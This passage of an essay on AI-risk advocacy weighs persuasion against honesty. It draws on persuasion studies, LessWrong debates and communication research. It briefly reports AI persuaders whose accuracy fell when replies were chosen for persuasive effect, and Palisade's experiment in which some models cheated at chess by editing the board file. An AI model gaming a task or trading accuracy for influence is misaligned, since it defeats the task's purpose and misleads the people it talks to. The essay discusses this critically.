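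The two don't always conflict. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they had learned more from the active sessions, perhaps because more advanced students are better at judging their own progress. But the newcomers at Harvard were not advanced students of AI risk, and a few questions about the talk's content would have shown whether they understood it.

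### What happens when persuasion is the target

Experiments with AI models show that a persuader who chooses arguments only by how many minds they change may give up accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models argue with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues, and fact-checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

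One of the researchers' methods was reward modelling. They trained a model on earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change somebody's mind. At each turn a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made a group of open-source models about 2.3 points more persuasive, and the share of their claims that were accurate fell by about 2.2 points. Nobody had asked for falsehoods, but the program ignored accuracy when choosing replies. A campaign might do the same by keeping whichever slogan moved people most.

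Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most effective persuasive strategy, but it often reduced accuracy. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78 per cent under the others. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average across the experiments was 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16 per cent, or about one, were inaccurate.

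The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. An advocate who checks every claim may therefore lose very little influence, though checking takes time that an opponent can spend making more claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first released June 2026) compared AI models with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. In text conversations about British policy, the AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. Its advantage appears to have come from writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the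 researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

In the preprint, audiences also judged the accuracy of what they were told poorly. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot. Asking an audience whether a talk was informative therefore won't show whether it was accurate.

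Even the persuasion had mostly worn off five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people might still end up better informed if the AI is more accurate than what they would otherwise have heard, and some of the models were more accurate than the human speakers.

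### Chatbots that argue for AI risk

Campaigners have started to use the same technology. One chatbot tries to convince visitors that AI could kill everyone. Its developer says the team worked hard to make it give only correct and valid arguments, and judged about a third of its replies basically perfect. The chatbot asks for each visitor's age and profession, partly to tailor its answers and partly to learn which arguments work on whom.

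Personalising the argument may achieve little. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it added less than half a point on average. Learning which arguments work is riskier, because the developer could end up choosing whichever true statements alarm people most. Costello and colleagues found that an AI could mislead even when most of what it said was accurate.

Long answers are also a problem. One visitor asked a short question and got a very long reply, and the developer said the team had not yet found a way to make the answers short and still valid. That is understandable, since the argument has many steps. But AI models also beat the debaters with long, instant replies, which may leave a reader little chance to think of objections. Another visitor told the chatbot that building advanced AI was like playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded. This visitor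 already wanted it stopped, but the chatbot kept trying to persuade them that all six were loaded.

A commenter suggested measuring the chatbot's success by asking people which three events are most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years, a question from the commenter's own research. A person counts as converted if AI appears on their list for the first time or moves up it. In that research, opinion articles and videos typically converted between 30 and 65 per cent of people. The question is easy to ask and hard to misread, but it measures only whether people rank AI higher, not whether they reason better about it, and a good horror film might raise AI's ranking just as much.

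Somebody else asked whether chatbots would be just as good at convincing people that AI is *not* a serious risk. Testing this would be a much better experiment. The developer could randomly assign visitors to two versions of the chatbot, one arguing each side, with the same model, accuracy instruction and length limit. If both shifted people's views equally, the original's success would be no evidence that it was right. If one side did better, that would be weaker evidence than it looked, since training may have made the model better at arguing that side, but the developer would still learn whether the method worked as well for an opponent.

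The developer declined to publish the chatbot's instructions because other people could use them dishonestly. Another commenter replied that a chatbot can argue honestly even if somebody could adapt its code to argue dishonestly. That is true, so visitors can't infer from the code's secrecy whether the chatbot they are talking to argues honestly.

### Asking listeners to state the view

A commenter on a contest for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk proposed testing whether people can answer questions as a person worried about AI would, instead of asking how seriously they now take the risk. The economist Bryan Caplan had called the general idea an ideological Turing test. In Caplan's version, a person passes by stating an opponent's view so well that judges can't distinguish them from someone who holds it.

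The commenter suggested a multiple-choice version, which would be easy to mark. Nora could ask her audience why an AI system might resist being switched off, and offer three answers: it would be afraid of dying, it would resent the people who made it, or it could not achieve its goal once it was off. People who worry about AI mostly have the last reason in mind, while listeners who learned about AI from films will probably choose one of the others. She could give the questions to a random half of the audience before the talk and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody improved just by answering them twice.

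A listener can get full marks and still think Nora is wrong, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. Exaggeration can easily raise a measure of concern. The commenter also expected people who understood the reasoning to be persuaded only if it was correct. That is too hopeful, because plenty of people understand a false theory perfectly and believe it. But when people understand the reasoning, a critic at least has something to correct.

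Someone could pass this test without ever having heard a serious objection, just as a member of a sect can recite its doctrine without a mistake. Nora could partly fill this gap by also asking her listeners to state the strongest case against her and having sceptics mark the answers. She would still need separate questions to find out whether her listeners had their facts right, were too sure of themselves or would accept a correction.

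The commenter foresaw that people may lose interest before they have learned enough to pass. A short message for them could aim only at getting them to look into the details, and Nora could count how many did. If she turned out to be wrong about AI, the worst result would be that some of them had wasted time reading about it.

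## Whether the stakes justify persuasion

The idea of testing whether listeners understand the argument came up during a contest in the spring of 2022, which *$20K in Prizes AI Safety Arguments Competition* announced on the forum LessWrong. The organisers offered $20,000, to be split among roughly 20 to 40 entries, for short arguments that AI risk is real and important. Entries could be paragraphs, or one-liners of 25 words or fewer, written for policymakers, technology executives or machine learning researchers. The organisers planned to test the entries on those audiences and use the best ones in outreach.

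John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, complained that the contest sounded "epistemically absolutely awful" because it paid for arguments optimised to convince, only for one side of the case, and asked for one-liners. He accepted that it might be worth running anyway, but he wanted people to face some complaints whenever they used such methods, so that nobody would use them lightly.

The organisers replied that they would reject misleading entries and wanted sound arguments that were also effective. One defender wrote that there was no time left and that serious political activism works this way. Another said it was natural, since most movements employ people to write slogans. A critic answered that the same argument would justify expelling dissidents, which movements also commonly do.

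LessWrong's moderators moved the contest announcement off the front page, which they reserve for attempts to explain rather than persuade. Wentworth saw this as a drawback that a worthwhile project could have, not as a judgment that the contest did more harm than good.

Some of the entries support his worry. One told policymakers that experts on average put the chance of human extinction at "10-20% (?)", question mark included. Another entrant submitted the same paragraph twice, comparing AI to corporations in one version and to governments in the other, presumably so that an advocate could pick whichever the audience distrusted. A third person recommended a line that had worked well in support of a false alarm. It came from a documentary made during the satanic panic, a scare about secret devil-worshipping cults for which investigators found no good evidence. The line told viewers that even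 if they didn't believe in the occult, other people did, and would do bad things because of it.

Judges can throw out misleading entries, but picking the most striking of the rest partly undoes their work. Suppose 100 people submit sound arguments and 100 submit subtly misleading ones, and the judges catch 80 of the misleading ones. One in six of the remaining 120 entries is then misleading. If misleading entries are three times as likely as sound ones to be striking enough to win, they will make up 37.5 per cent of the winners. The figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever exaggeration helps an entry to win.

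Several people proposed also paying for arguments against AI risk, or for refutations of the entries. One objector thought it would be odd to pay for better rhetoric for the other side, since the two sets of slogans might cancel out. Someone else replied that they would cancel out only if being right gave neither side an advantage. When the organisers published the results, they also announced *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials*, which paid for explanations of AI safety that the public could follow. These bounties were much closer to what Wentworth had wanted.

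### The argument from the stakes

One commenter defended the contest on the grounds that the world might literally be ending, that careful reasoning had so far failed to persuade politicians, and that ordinary political persuasion had a far better record. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. AI may cause a catastrophe that dwarfs almost every other concern.
2. Accurate explanation will not move enough people in time to prevent it.
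3. Messages optimised to persuade will.
4. The damage these messages do to trust and reasoning is smaller than the gain.
5. So advocates should use them.

If the size of the catastrophe justifies a misleading slogan, it also justifies faking an experiment. A campaign that lowers the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by a hundredth of a percentage point saves 800,000 lives on average, and hardly anyone would sacrifice that many people to keep a slogan accurate. The same calculation applies to a faked experiment, yet the organisers wouldn't accept even a misleading sentence.

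The calculation is wrong because it treats lost trust as a small harm, separate from the risk of catastrophe. If legislators stop believing advocates, or the public demands a useless law, a catastrophe becomes more likely. Let *g* be the amount by which a campaign lowers the risk through extra support, and *h* the amount by which it raises the risk through lost trust and worse decisions. With *N* lives at stake, the campaign saves *N* × (*g* − *h*) lives on average. A larger *N* makes the effect larger, but it cannot make a harmful campaign helpful. If *N* is 8 billion, *g* is 0.01 percentage points and *h* is 0.02, the campaign causes 800,000 additional deaths on average.

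High stakes weaken objections to persuasion that have nothing to do with survival. Someone may think it wrong to manipulate people even for their own safety, but that view is harder to maintain when the alternative is extinction. However, the strength of this argument depends on the speaker's own estimate of the danger. Victor, who is nearly certain of a catastrophe, will find it more compelling than Nora does. He may also be badly mistaken, and an audience that has heard only his slogans has no way to tell.

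### Whether advocates would win with slogans

Opponents of strict AI regulation can optimise their messages too, and they may have more money. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million that opposes such regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. If the outcome depends on who can test and broadcast more slogans, advocates of regulation could easily lose.

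A side that is right but poorer than its opponents should prefer asymmetric methods, which favour the truth, to slogans. The usual defence of slogans is that opponents will use them anyway, so an advocate who gives them up surrenders. That is a good reply to anyone who wants advocates to be dull, but it doesn't show that slogans are their best option.

### Trust

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and OliviaJ, who had moved to Washington, worry that people working on AI policy are risking trust that would be hard to regain. Habryka had often heard that effective altruists in Washington were recruiting one another into important posts while asking recruits to play down the connection. He feared that officials who discovered this would turn on everyone associated with the movement, as in the McCarthy era, because they couldn't tell who belonged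 to it.

He thought the movement had lost any right to this kind of secrecy in 2022, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed in a vast fraud. The organisers of the arguments contest had thanked a programme run by FTX's charitable arm. OliviaJ had more sympathy for people who keep quiet. She had heard of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they mentioned extinction, and journalists can distort what they learn. But she also objected to people explicitly playing down their fears or their connections.

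A speaker can lose trust just by discussing the problem. In October 1989 *Discover* magazine quoted Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist who often spoke to the press. He said scientists had in effect promised to tell the whole truth, with all their doubts and caveats. As human beings, though, they also wanted to prevent disastrous climate change, which required public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could resolve. Each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest". He added, "I hope that means being both."

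Critics quoted the passage for decades, usually without its last sentence, as proof that climate scientists exaggerate. After the economist Julian Simon used it in the American Physical Society's newsletter in 1996, Schneider replied that he had been complaining about the demands of soundbites, not recommending exaggeration. He advised scientists to choose metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to back up short statements with articles and books that contain the caveats.

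The whole passage supports Schneider's reading better than Simon's, though "we have to" sounds like an endorsement until the last sentence. "I hope" also leaves open what a scientist should do when being both effective and honest is impossible. Schneider's later advice is more useful, and a 25-word one-liner with no supporting material doesn't follow it.

### What advocacy does to advocates and to policy

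People who argue for a position tend to start believing it. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, which assign speakers to a side at random. Debaters came to think that the facts favoured their side and grew more confident in its case, and an hour of exchanging arguments with opponents didn't remove the effect. This is firmer evidence than Davis or Yudkowsky had for their guesses about how filtering affects a speaker. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but a campaigner may repeat the same case for years.

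A campaign can also pass its mistakes on to honest recruits. *On Lies and Liars* describes groups that collect replies to every concern newcomers might raise. Changing the group's behaviour would be hard, so it keeps the replies that best silence people. The newcomer hears a well-rehearsed answer to each doubt, concludes that the group has thought about everything, and repeats the answers to others. A movement can reduce this danger by letting its researchers criticise its campaigners in public, as Wentworth did.

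A public that has learned only a slogan may support the wrong policy. Shah feared this would happen to people who worry about milder risks, but it can also happen to people who worry about extinction. One commenter compared the demand that AI development "should stop" to Iranian leftists' demand for an end to the monarchy. The leftists had a point, but many of them didn't want the regime that came next. Advocates can reply that legislators settle the details of a law. This reply is most convincing when the campaign already supports a particular bill and experts have checked that it would help.

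### The case for candour

Many advocates think they can be both honest and effective. They argue that saying plainly what they believe has seldom failed to persuade, because hardly anyone has tried it.

Leahy and Gabe, who both worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, made the angriest version of this case in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They had met many people who privately wanted AI companies to stop trying to build human-level AI. These people thought a stop was impossible, so they campaigned for something milder without saying they wanted a stop. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, because it predictably leaves listeners with false beliefs. They argued that it also makes honesty harder for others. When Leahy and Gabe told politicians that development should stop, they often heard that most AI safety experts disagreed.

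Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They accused supporters, including the researcher Paul Christiano, of praising these policies more loudly than they admitted wanting a halt. Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. Another commenter pointed out that some supporters thought well-designed rules of this kind, enforced by a regulator, could bring the risk below 5 per cent. Those supporters didn't believe a halt was the only acceptable option, so they weren't concealing that belief.

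It is often hard to tell whether someone is hiding a belief. Commenters on the post argued about a Senate hearing at which a senator mentioned "apocalyptic" risks and Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, answered that he didn't know. One commenter thought Matheny was being evasive. Another watched the recording and noticed that the senator had finished by asking how fast AI was progressing and *when* the dangers might arrive, which hardly anyone can answer with confidence. The second commenter later conceded that Matheny did seem to have avoided discussing the risk.

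People who campaigned for candour did not always practise it. In October 2023 ControlAI, whose director also worked at Conjecture, sent a truck around London's Parliament Square to attack responsible scaling. The truck played a video of Christiano estimating the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent. One commenter thought the quotations were accurate but that viewers might assume the people shown agreed with the rest of the campaign. ControlAI's website had not yet named its director. Habryka alleged that Conjecture had earlier pressed him to delete comments critical of OpenAI, to protect its own relations with that company. OliviaJ, a former employee, had heard a somewhat different story from Conjecture.

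None of this refutes the argument, and OliviaJ agreed with much of it. She thought policy advocates often sound wrong even when each statement is true. They talk about balancing innovation and safety in a tone that nobody would use if they thought everyone might die, so a listener may reasonably conclude that the advocates don't believe the danger is that serious.

### Soares and the senator's dinner companions

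Nate Soares, whose talk at Harvard raised the audience's estimates, made a more cheerful case for candour in 2025, shortly before his book came out. He described a dinner where he had encouraged the other guests to speak frankly to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI could start improving itself and wipe everyone out, perhaps within three years.

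Soares also had endorsements for the book, which states its conclusion in its title. His team approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. Soares admitted the evidence was filtered in places. Few of the celebrities he emailed replied, most people working in AI declined to comment, and no member of Congress would endorse the book publicly, although some praised it in private. Seven people is also a very small sample, and people can recommend a book without accepting its conclusion.

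Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to report on safety. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought a weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill was too timid to make sense, because nobody who believed everyone might die would ask for annual reports. In his view, politicians therefore looked for another motive and assumed that big companies wanted rules to keep out their rivals. He acknowledged that the veto was consistent with both explanations. He also recalled thinking at the time that a franker bill would be *less* likely to pass but would improve the public conversation.

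One critic thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. If so, bluntness may not have been good advice in 2023 even if it worked in 2025, as Soares himself acknowledged.

### People who have never been told

Alfour (2026) argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most policy organisations are working on the wrong problem, because they act as if people needed persuading, and so worry about looking respectable, when most of the public and most lawmakers have never heard of extinction risk or what it would take to prevent it. Gabriel Alfour, the "Gabe" who wrote with Leahy, devised ControlAI's plan of simply telling lawmakers about both. He would consider practical compromises only after every politician had been informed.

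Telling more lawmakers about AI risk could convince more of them than making the argument more persuasive. Suppose 10 per cent of lawmakers have heard the argument and 20 per cent of those accept it, so that 2 per cent of all lawmakers are convinced. Making the argument twice as persuasive would raise this to 4 per cent, while telling every lawmaker the same argument would raise it to 20 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is probably too high, since those who heard first may have been the most interested, but telling everyone would still convince more lawmakers even if the true figure were much lower.

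ControlAI has achieved a lot for a small organisation. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, its team of three persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. A defender of the campaign adds that it briefed more than 150 representatives, and that the House of Lords held two debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible moratorium on superintelligence. One person at ControlAI also got a cross-party group of Canadian MPs to speak on the record.

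A critic commenting on *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* was unimpressed by the briefings, which measure effort, and by the 35 members of the Commons who had signed ControlAI's statement. The critic wanted to see representatives who had made an AI takeover one of their main issues. That standard is demanding, but a politician risks very little by signing a statement. The record does show that talk of extinction doesn't make every lawmaker end the meeting. It does not show whether candour works better than a milder approach. ControlAI could test this by choosing at random which lawmakers hear about extinction first and comparing what they do over the following year.

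Polling is less encouraging. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, which found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, even though warnings of extinction became more common. The warnings may not have caused the fall, because millions of people got used to harmless chatbots in the same period. But the fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that hearing the message is enough to raise concern.

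Support for caution doesn't seem to depend on that concern. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64 per cent said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. It is easy to agree that AI should be proven safe first, so the figure probably overstates how many people would accept the drawbacks of waiting.

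### The limits of candour

Candour protects listeners from being misled about the speaker, but Victor could be candid and still mislead them about the world, because he could be wrong.

Soares's advice makes this more likely in one respect. He tells people to state their concerns as if they were obvious and sensible, because listeners take embarrassment as a sign that an idea is foolish. That is probably true, but listeners also take confidence as a sign that an idea is right, so a confident manner helps a mistaken speaker just as much. Several readers objected that a speaker shouldn't treat as obvious something that isn't obvious to the audience. Soares replied that nobody should fake certainty. He wanted people to start with the part they were sure of, namely that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. Another reader, who rejected the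 book's title, similarly suggested that speakers find the position they can defend without embarrassment and state that.

Bluntness can also drive away potential allies. In the comments on Soares's essay, one person argued that advocates should call people who build advanced AI evil, and the discussion soon turned to Adolf Eichmann. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, who had preordered the book, said he was happy to talk to people who disagreed with him but would not accept Nazi comparisons. The accusers may have been sincere, but they insulted someone who shared their worry about the danger.

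The worst reactions to a warning may come from people the speaker never meets. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses an attack linked to a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. The article suggests that such an attack may have been a foreseeable result of how the movement raised the alarm. One attack doesn't justify concealing a real danger, but it is a reason to tell frightened people how they can lawfully respond.

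Blunt campaigners can still help moderate ones. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found in experiments on animal rights and climate activism that people supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics. A movement might do well with both kinds of advocate. But this only supports having advocates who really are moderate, and doesn't give Victor an excuse to pretend to be one.

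### The charge of fearmongering

People are least likely to believe a candid warning about AI when it comes from a company that sells it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote about his fear of the technology. Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was trying to get the government to adopt rules that would hurt its competitors.

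Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company sold its models to tens of thousands of startups and had no reason to harm them. He also pointed out that SB 53, a California safety law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush small competitors, but it doesn't show that the fear is justified, and a company could still profit from a reputation for caution.

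Leahy and Gabe make nearly the opposite accusation, that many leaders of AI companies privately think development should stop but won't say so because it would hurt them in the race. Both accusations could be true of the same executive, who might exaggerate how powerful the next model will be while understating how much he would like everyone to slow down.

*On Lies and Liars* recommends asking people concrete questions in public, where they can't give each listener a different answer. A senator who suspects a chief executive of fearmongering could ask, "If your competitors agreed to stop, and you could check that they had, would you stop too?" The executive would find it awkward to say yes if the warnings were only advertising, or to say no while secretly wanting to stop.

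## Ways to keep a persuasive case honest

Most audiences never get to question an advocate, as a senator can when testing whether a chief executive is sincere. Advocates who want to be both persuasive and reliable therefore have to answer the likely questions in advance, which takes time and sometimes loses them support.

### Answer the main objections

Persuasion researchers divide two-sided messages into refutational ones, which state an objection and answer it, and non-refutational ones, which state an objection without answering it. A speaker gives a refutational message when she says, "Some researchers expect companies to catch dangerous faults in testing. They may, but a system that recognises a test could behave well until the test ends." If she stopped after the first sentence, her message would be non-refutational.

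*Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* (Allen, 1991) found that two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones if they answered the objections they raised, and less persuasive if they didn't. The results fitted the "discounting hypothesis", which holds that listeners give less weight to a speaker who seems to be hiding the other side.

According to *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis found that answering objections made messages slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones (a correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies), while mentioning objections without answering them made messages slightly less persuasive (−0.05 across 65 studies). If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average reader of the answered version is more persuaded than about 56 per cent of those who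 read the one-sided version. That figure drops to about 46 per cent when the objections go unanswered.

These are averages, and a particular message can do much better or worse. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, combined all 107 studies and found an average effect of almost exactly zero, because the effects of the two kinds of message roughly cancel out. They calculated that a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere between −0.28 and 0.27. Answering objections is a reasonable bet, but Nora can't count on it to persuade people.

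This research helps explain why people's estimates fell when AI Impacts listed unanswered counterarguments under its arguments for AI risk. Unanswered objections usually make a case only slightly less persuasive, but the arguments alone raised estimates so little that even a small effect could produce a net fall. The poll was small, though, and estimates may have fallen because some of the counterarguments were good.

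Nora should ask a critic to choose the objection she answers, because she may be tempted to pick a weak one, which would make her look fair while hiding the strongest criticism. If she has no good answer, she should say so and accept that she will probably persuade fewer people.

Balance can reduce support even when a speaker does it well. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, rewrote persuasive texts to include drawbacks, uncertainties, the quality of the evidence and corrections of likely misunderstandings. British readers trusted the balanced text about COVID-19 vaccines as much as the persuasive one and were just as willing to be vaccinated. They trusted the balanced text about nuclear power more than the persuasive one, but the persuasive one produced more support for nuclear power.

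A campaigner who measures success only by the number of supporters would choose the persuasive text about nuclear power. However, people who already doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced text about them more. If that also holds for AI, balance would help Nora most when she talks to sceptics.

### Put the uncertainty in numbers

Experts often worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first, 1,122 people read an estimate of unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some also saw a range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows their average trust on a seven-point scale.

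| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The estimate and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The estimate and a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust when people saw a range could have been due to chance. Four online experiments combined did show that a range slightly reduces trust in the number, but they showed no clear effect on trust in its source. The researchers then tested a range in a real article on the BBC News website. Some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9 per cent, and others also saw a range of 3.7 to 4.1 per cent. The range made the figure seem less certain, but readers trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

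Adding only the word "estimated" had no detectable effect, even on how uncertain people thought the number was. So if Nora says "an estimated 10 per cent", she hasn't really warned anyone that the number is uncertain.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17 per cent of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A verbal warning of uncertainty lowered both. A second study, in Britain, included forecasts of deaths in the coming week, and adding a range didn't significantly reduce trust in those forecasts.

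Other studies have had less encouraging results. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which ranges made a government agency seem honest and competent to many people, but dishonest or incompetent to between 8 and 20 per cent. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused less-educated women and made them trust the information less.

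AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of the 2020 research says that stating uncertainty in numbers "is fine". That is a fair summary for official statistics, but Nora's one in ten is a personal judgment. Giving it as "between 8 and 12 per cent" would make it sound like a measurement. She could say instead, "My own guess is one in ten. Well-informed people say anything from under one in a hundred to over nine in ten." Nobody in these experiments saw a range that wide, so some listeners may decide that the whole subject is guesswork, which is partly true.

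### Say whose claim it is

Suppose Priya puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent, then hears three speakers describe evidence that AI systems deceive people. If they describe three separate findings, and each doubles her odds, her estimate should rise to 47 per cent. If they all describe the same experiment, it should rise only to 18 per cent. She can't tell which estimate is right unless the speakers name their sources.

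Naming sources also seems to help persuasion a little. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* reports an average correlation of 0.07 between the two across 13 studies. Spelling out the steps of an argument had a stronger correlation with persuasion, 0.14 across 18 studies. Most of the sources named in the first 13 studies were ones people would respect, so naming an anonymous blog post may not bring the same benefit.

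Nora should also say which claims other people dispute. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* advises health communicators to identify the type of uncertainty they face, because a gap in knowledge differs from conflicting evidence. Nora faces both. Nobody has observed how an AI far more capable than people would behave, and people who have often read the same papers disagree about whether today's training methods produce anything like a goal.

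A speaker could say: "The one in ten is my own estimate. The survey figures come from AI Impacts. Researchers disagree about whether training gives these systems goals, and I think it does." This takes longer than "experts warn" and loses some of the authority of citing experts, because listeners can see that the most alarming number is the speaker's own. The experiments on ranges don't show how listeners would react to the sentence about researchers disagreeing, since most of them gave people one official figure and didn't mention any disagreement between experts.

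### Give the conditions with the result

Nora can make it harder for people to drop an experiment's conditions by putting them first, in the same sentence as the result.

Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour and publicises the results, ran an experiment in which AI models played chess. Some of them cheated by editing the file that recorded the position on the board. "AI models cheat when they are losing" is easy to repeat but leaves out most of what the experiment involved. "When AI models could edit the board file and had no other way to win, some of them edited it" is better because a journalist would have to deliberately cut the first half to quote only the second.

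Evidence is mixed on whether admitting limits hurts a speaker's credibility. Kerr and colleagues' paper on balanced messages cites studies in which people trusted claims less after learning that the research behind them was poor. In other studies, scientists who disclosed the limitations of their evidence became more credible or lost no credibility. None of this evidence shows whether people are more likely to repeat a condition when it comes at the start of a sentence, so the advice to put conditions first rests on common sense.

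Stating the conditions behind a result makes it less surprising. A model that cheats when it has no other way to win sounds less sinister than one that simply cheats. But if people are shocked only because they don't know the conditions, they have misunderstood the result.

### Correct mistakes where people saw them

"AI 2027" set a fairly good example by correcting its graph on the page where the original had appeared, but people who had only seen a copy on social media may never have heard about the correction. An advocate who posts a wrong graph should post the correction from the same account and show both versions, so that people recognise the one they saw.

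Opponents will use an admitted mistake against the case. One commenter on AI-risk outreach had spent years reading a blog that found statistical errors in studies of past climates. Some climate scientists seemed unwilling to concede any mistake because they expected hostile news outlets to report it. The commenter thought they were right to expect this, but still preferred honesty, even if it hurt the cause in opinion polls.

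Correcting a claim may damage trust more if the original claim was confident. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 people in Britain to imagine an official announcing a new vaccine. Half read that it was 60 per cent effective and would significantly reduce infections. The rest read that it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective and would "hopefully" reduce them. Both groups trusted the official equally at first. Everyone then read that, according to better research, the vaccine was closer to 40 per cent effective, and trust fell further among those who had read the confident version.

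The cautious official's range was also wrong, because it didn't include 40, yet the caution still helped. The two announcements differed in several ways, so the benefit may not have come from the range. The bad news also came from outside research, and people might react differently to a speaker who corrects herself.

Nora should also check whether her corrections favor one side. If she quickly corrects figures that understate the danger but leaves exaggerated ones alone, she is filtering evidence again, even if every correction is accurate.

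### Find out what readers now believe

A friend of one writer on AI communication made a poster for PauseAI to explain the difference between AI built for one task, such as chess, and general AI, which can do many. It showed a general AI inventing a chess program and using it. The writer's partner took it to mean that a general AI is an AI that makes chess programs. A survey of how worried people were after seeing the poster would not have revealed this misunderstanding.

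Asking a few people to explain a draft in their own words takes little effort and usually reveals the worst problems. Palisade did this on a larger scale in 2025, holding about 65 sessions with small groups, mostly students who came to its office and people it recruited through survey websites. It paid them to listen to explanations of AI risk, noted what confused or surprised them, then revised the material and tried it on new groups. It planned to use what it learned in videos and similar work.

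In a 2026 online discussion, people disagreed about whether Palisade was persuading or informing. One commenter approved of Palisade because it seemed mostly to interview people, give them useful information and let them draw their own conclusions. A staff member rejected this flattering description, saying that Palisade usually had particular points it wanted to explain and that participants' own questions had set the direction in perhaps three of the 65 sessions.

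A critic thought people could roughly guess Palisade's results from its opinions, and that Palisade chose information partly to move people towards those opinions. Someone from Palisade compared its work to research by people who expect to find that cigarettes cause cancer. Such researchers can still do good work if they report negative results and don't overstate their findings. Palisade publishes its transcripts and code, and says it doesn't consider current models dangerous in the way it fears most. Palisade had expected some models to cheat at chess but couldn't predict which ones.

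This is a good answer to the suggestion that Palisade decides its results in advance, but a weaker answer to the point about selection, because an honest researcher can still choose experiments that are likely to produce alarming results. Publishing everything lets other people check the experiments Palisade ran, but it doesn't show what would have happened in experiments Palisade never thought to run.

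Palisade's work is persuasion because it aims to change what people believe, although much of it is explanation. The sessions improve people's reasoning and understanding of the material if Palisade keeps slides because they clear up confusion, but choosing the most alarming slides would make it better at frightening people. One useful check would be whether Palisade also corrects misunderstandings that make people *too* worried.

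### Repairing a pitch

Here is an 80-word pitch that Nora might give if she thought only about winning support:

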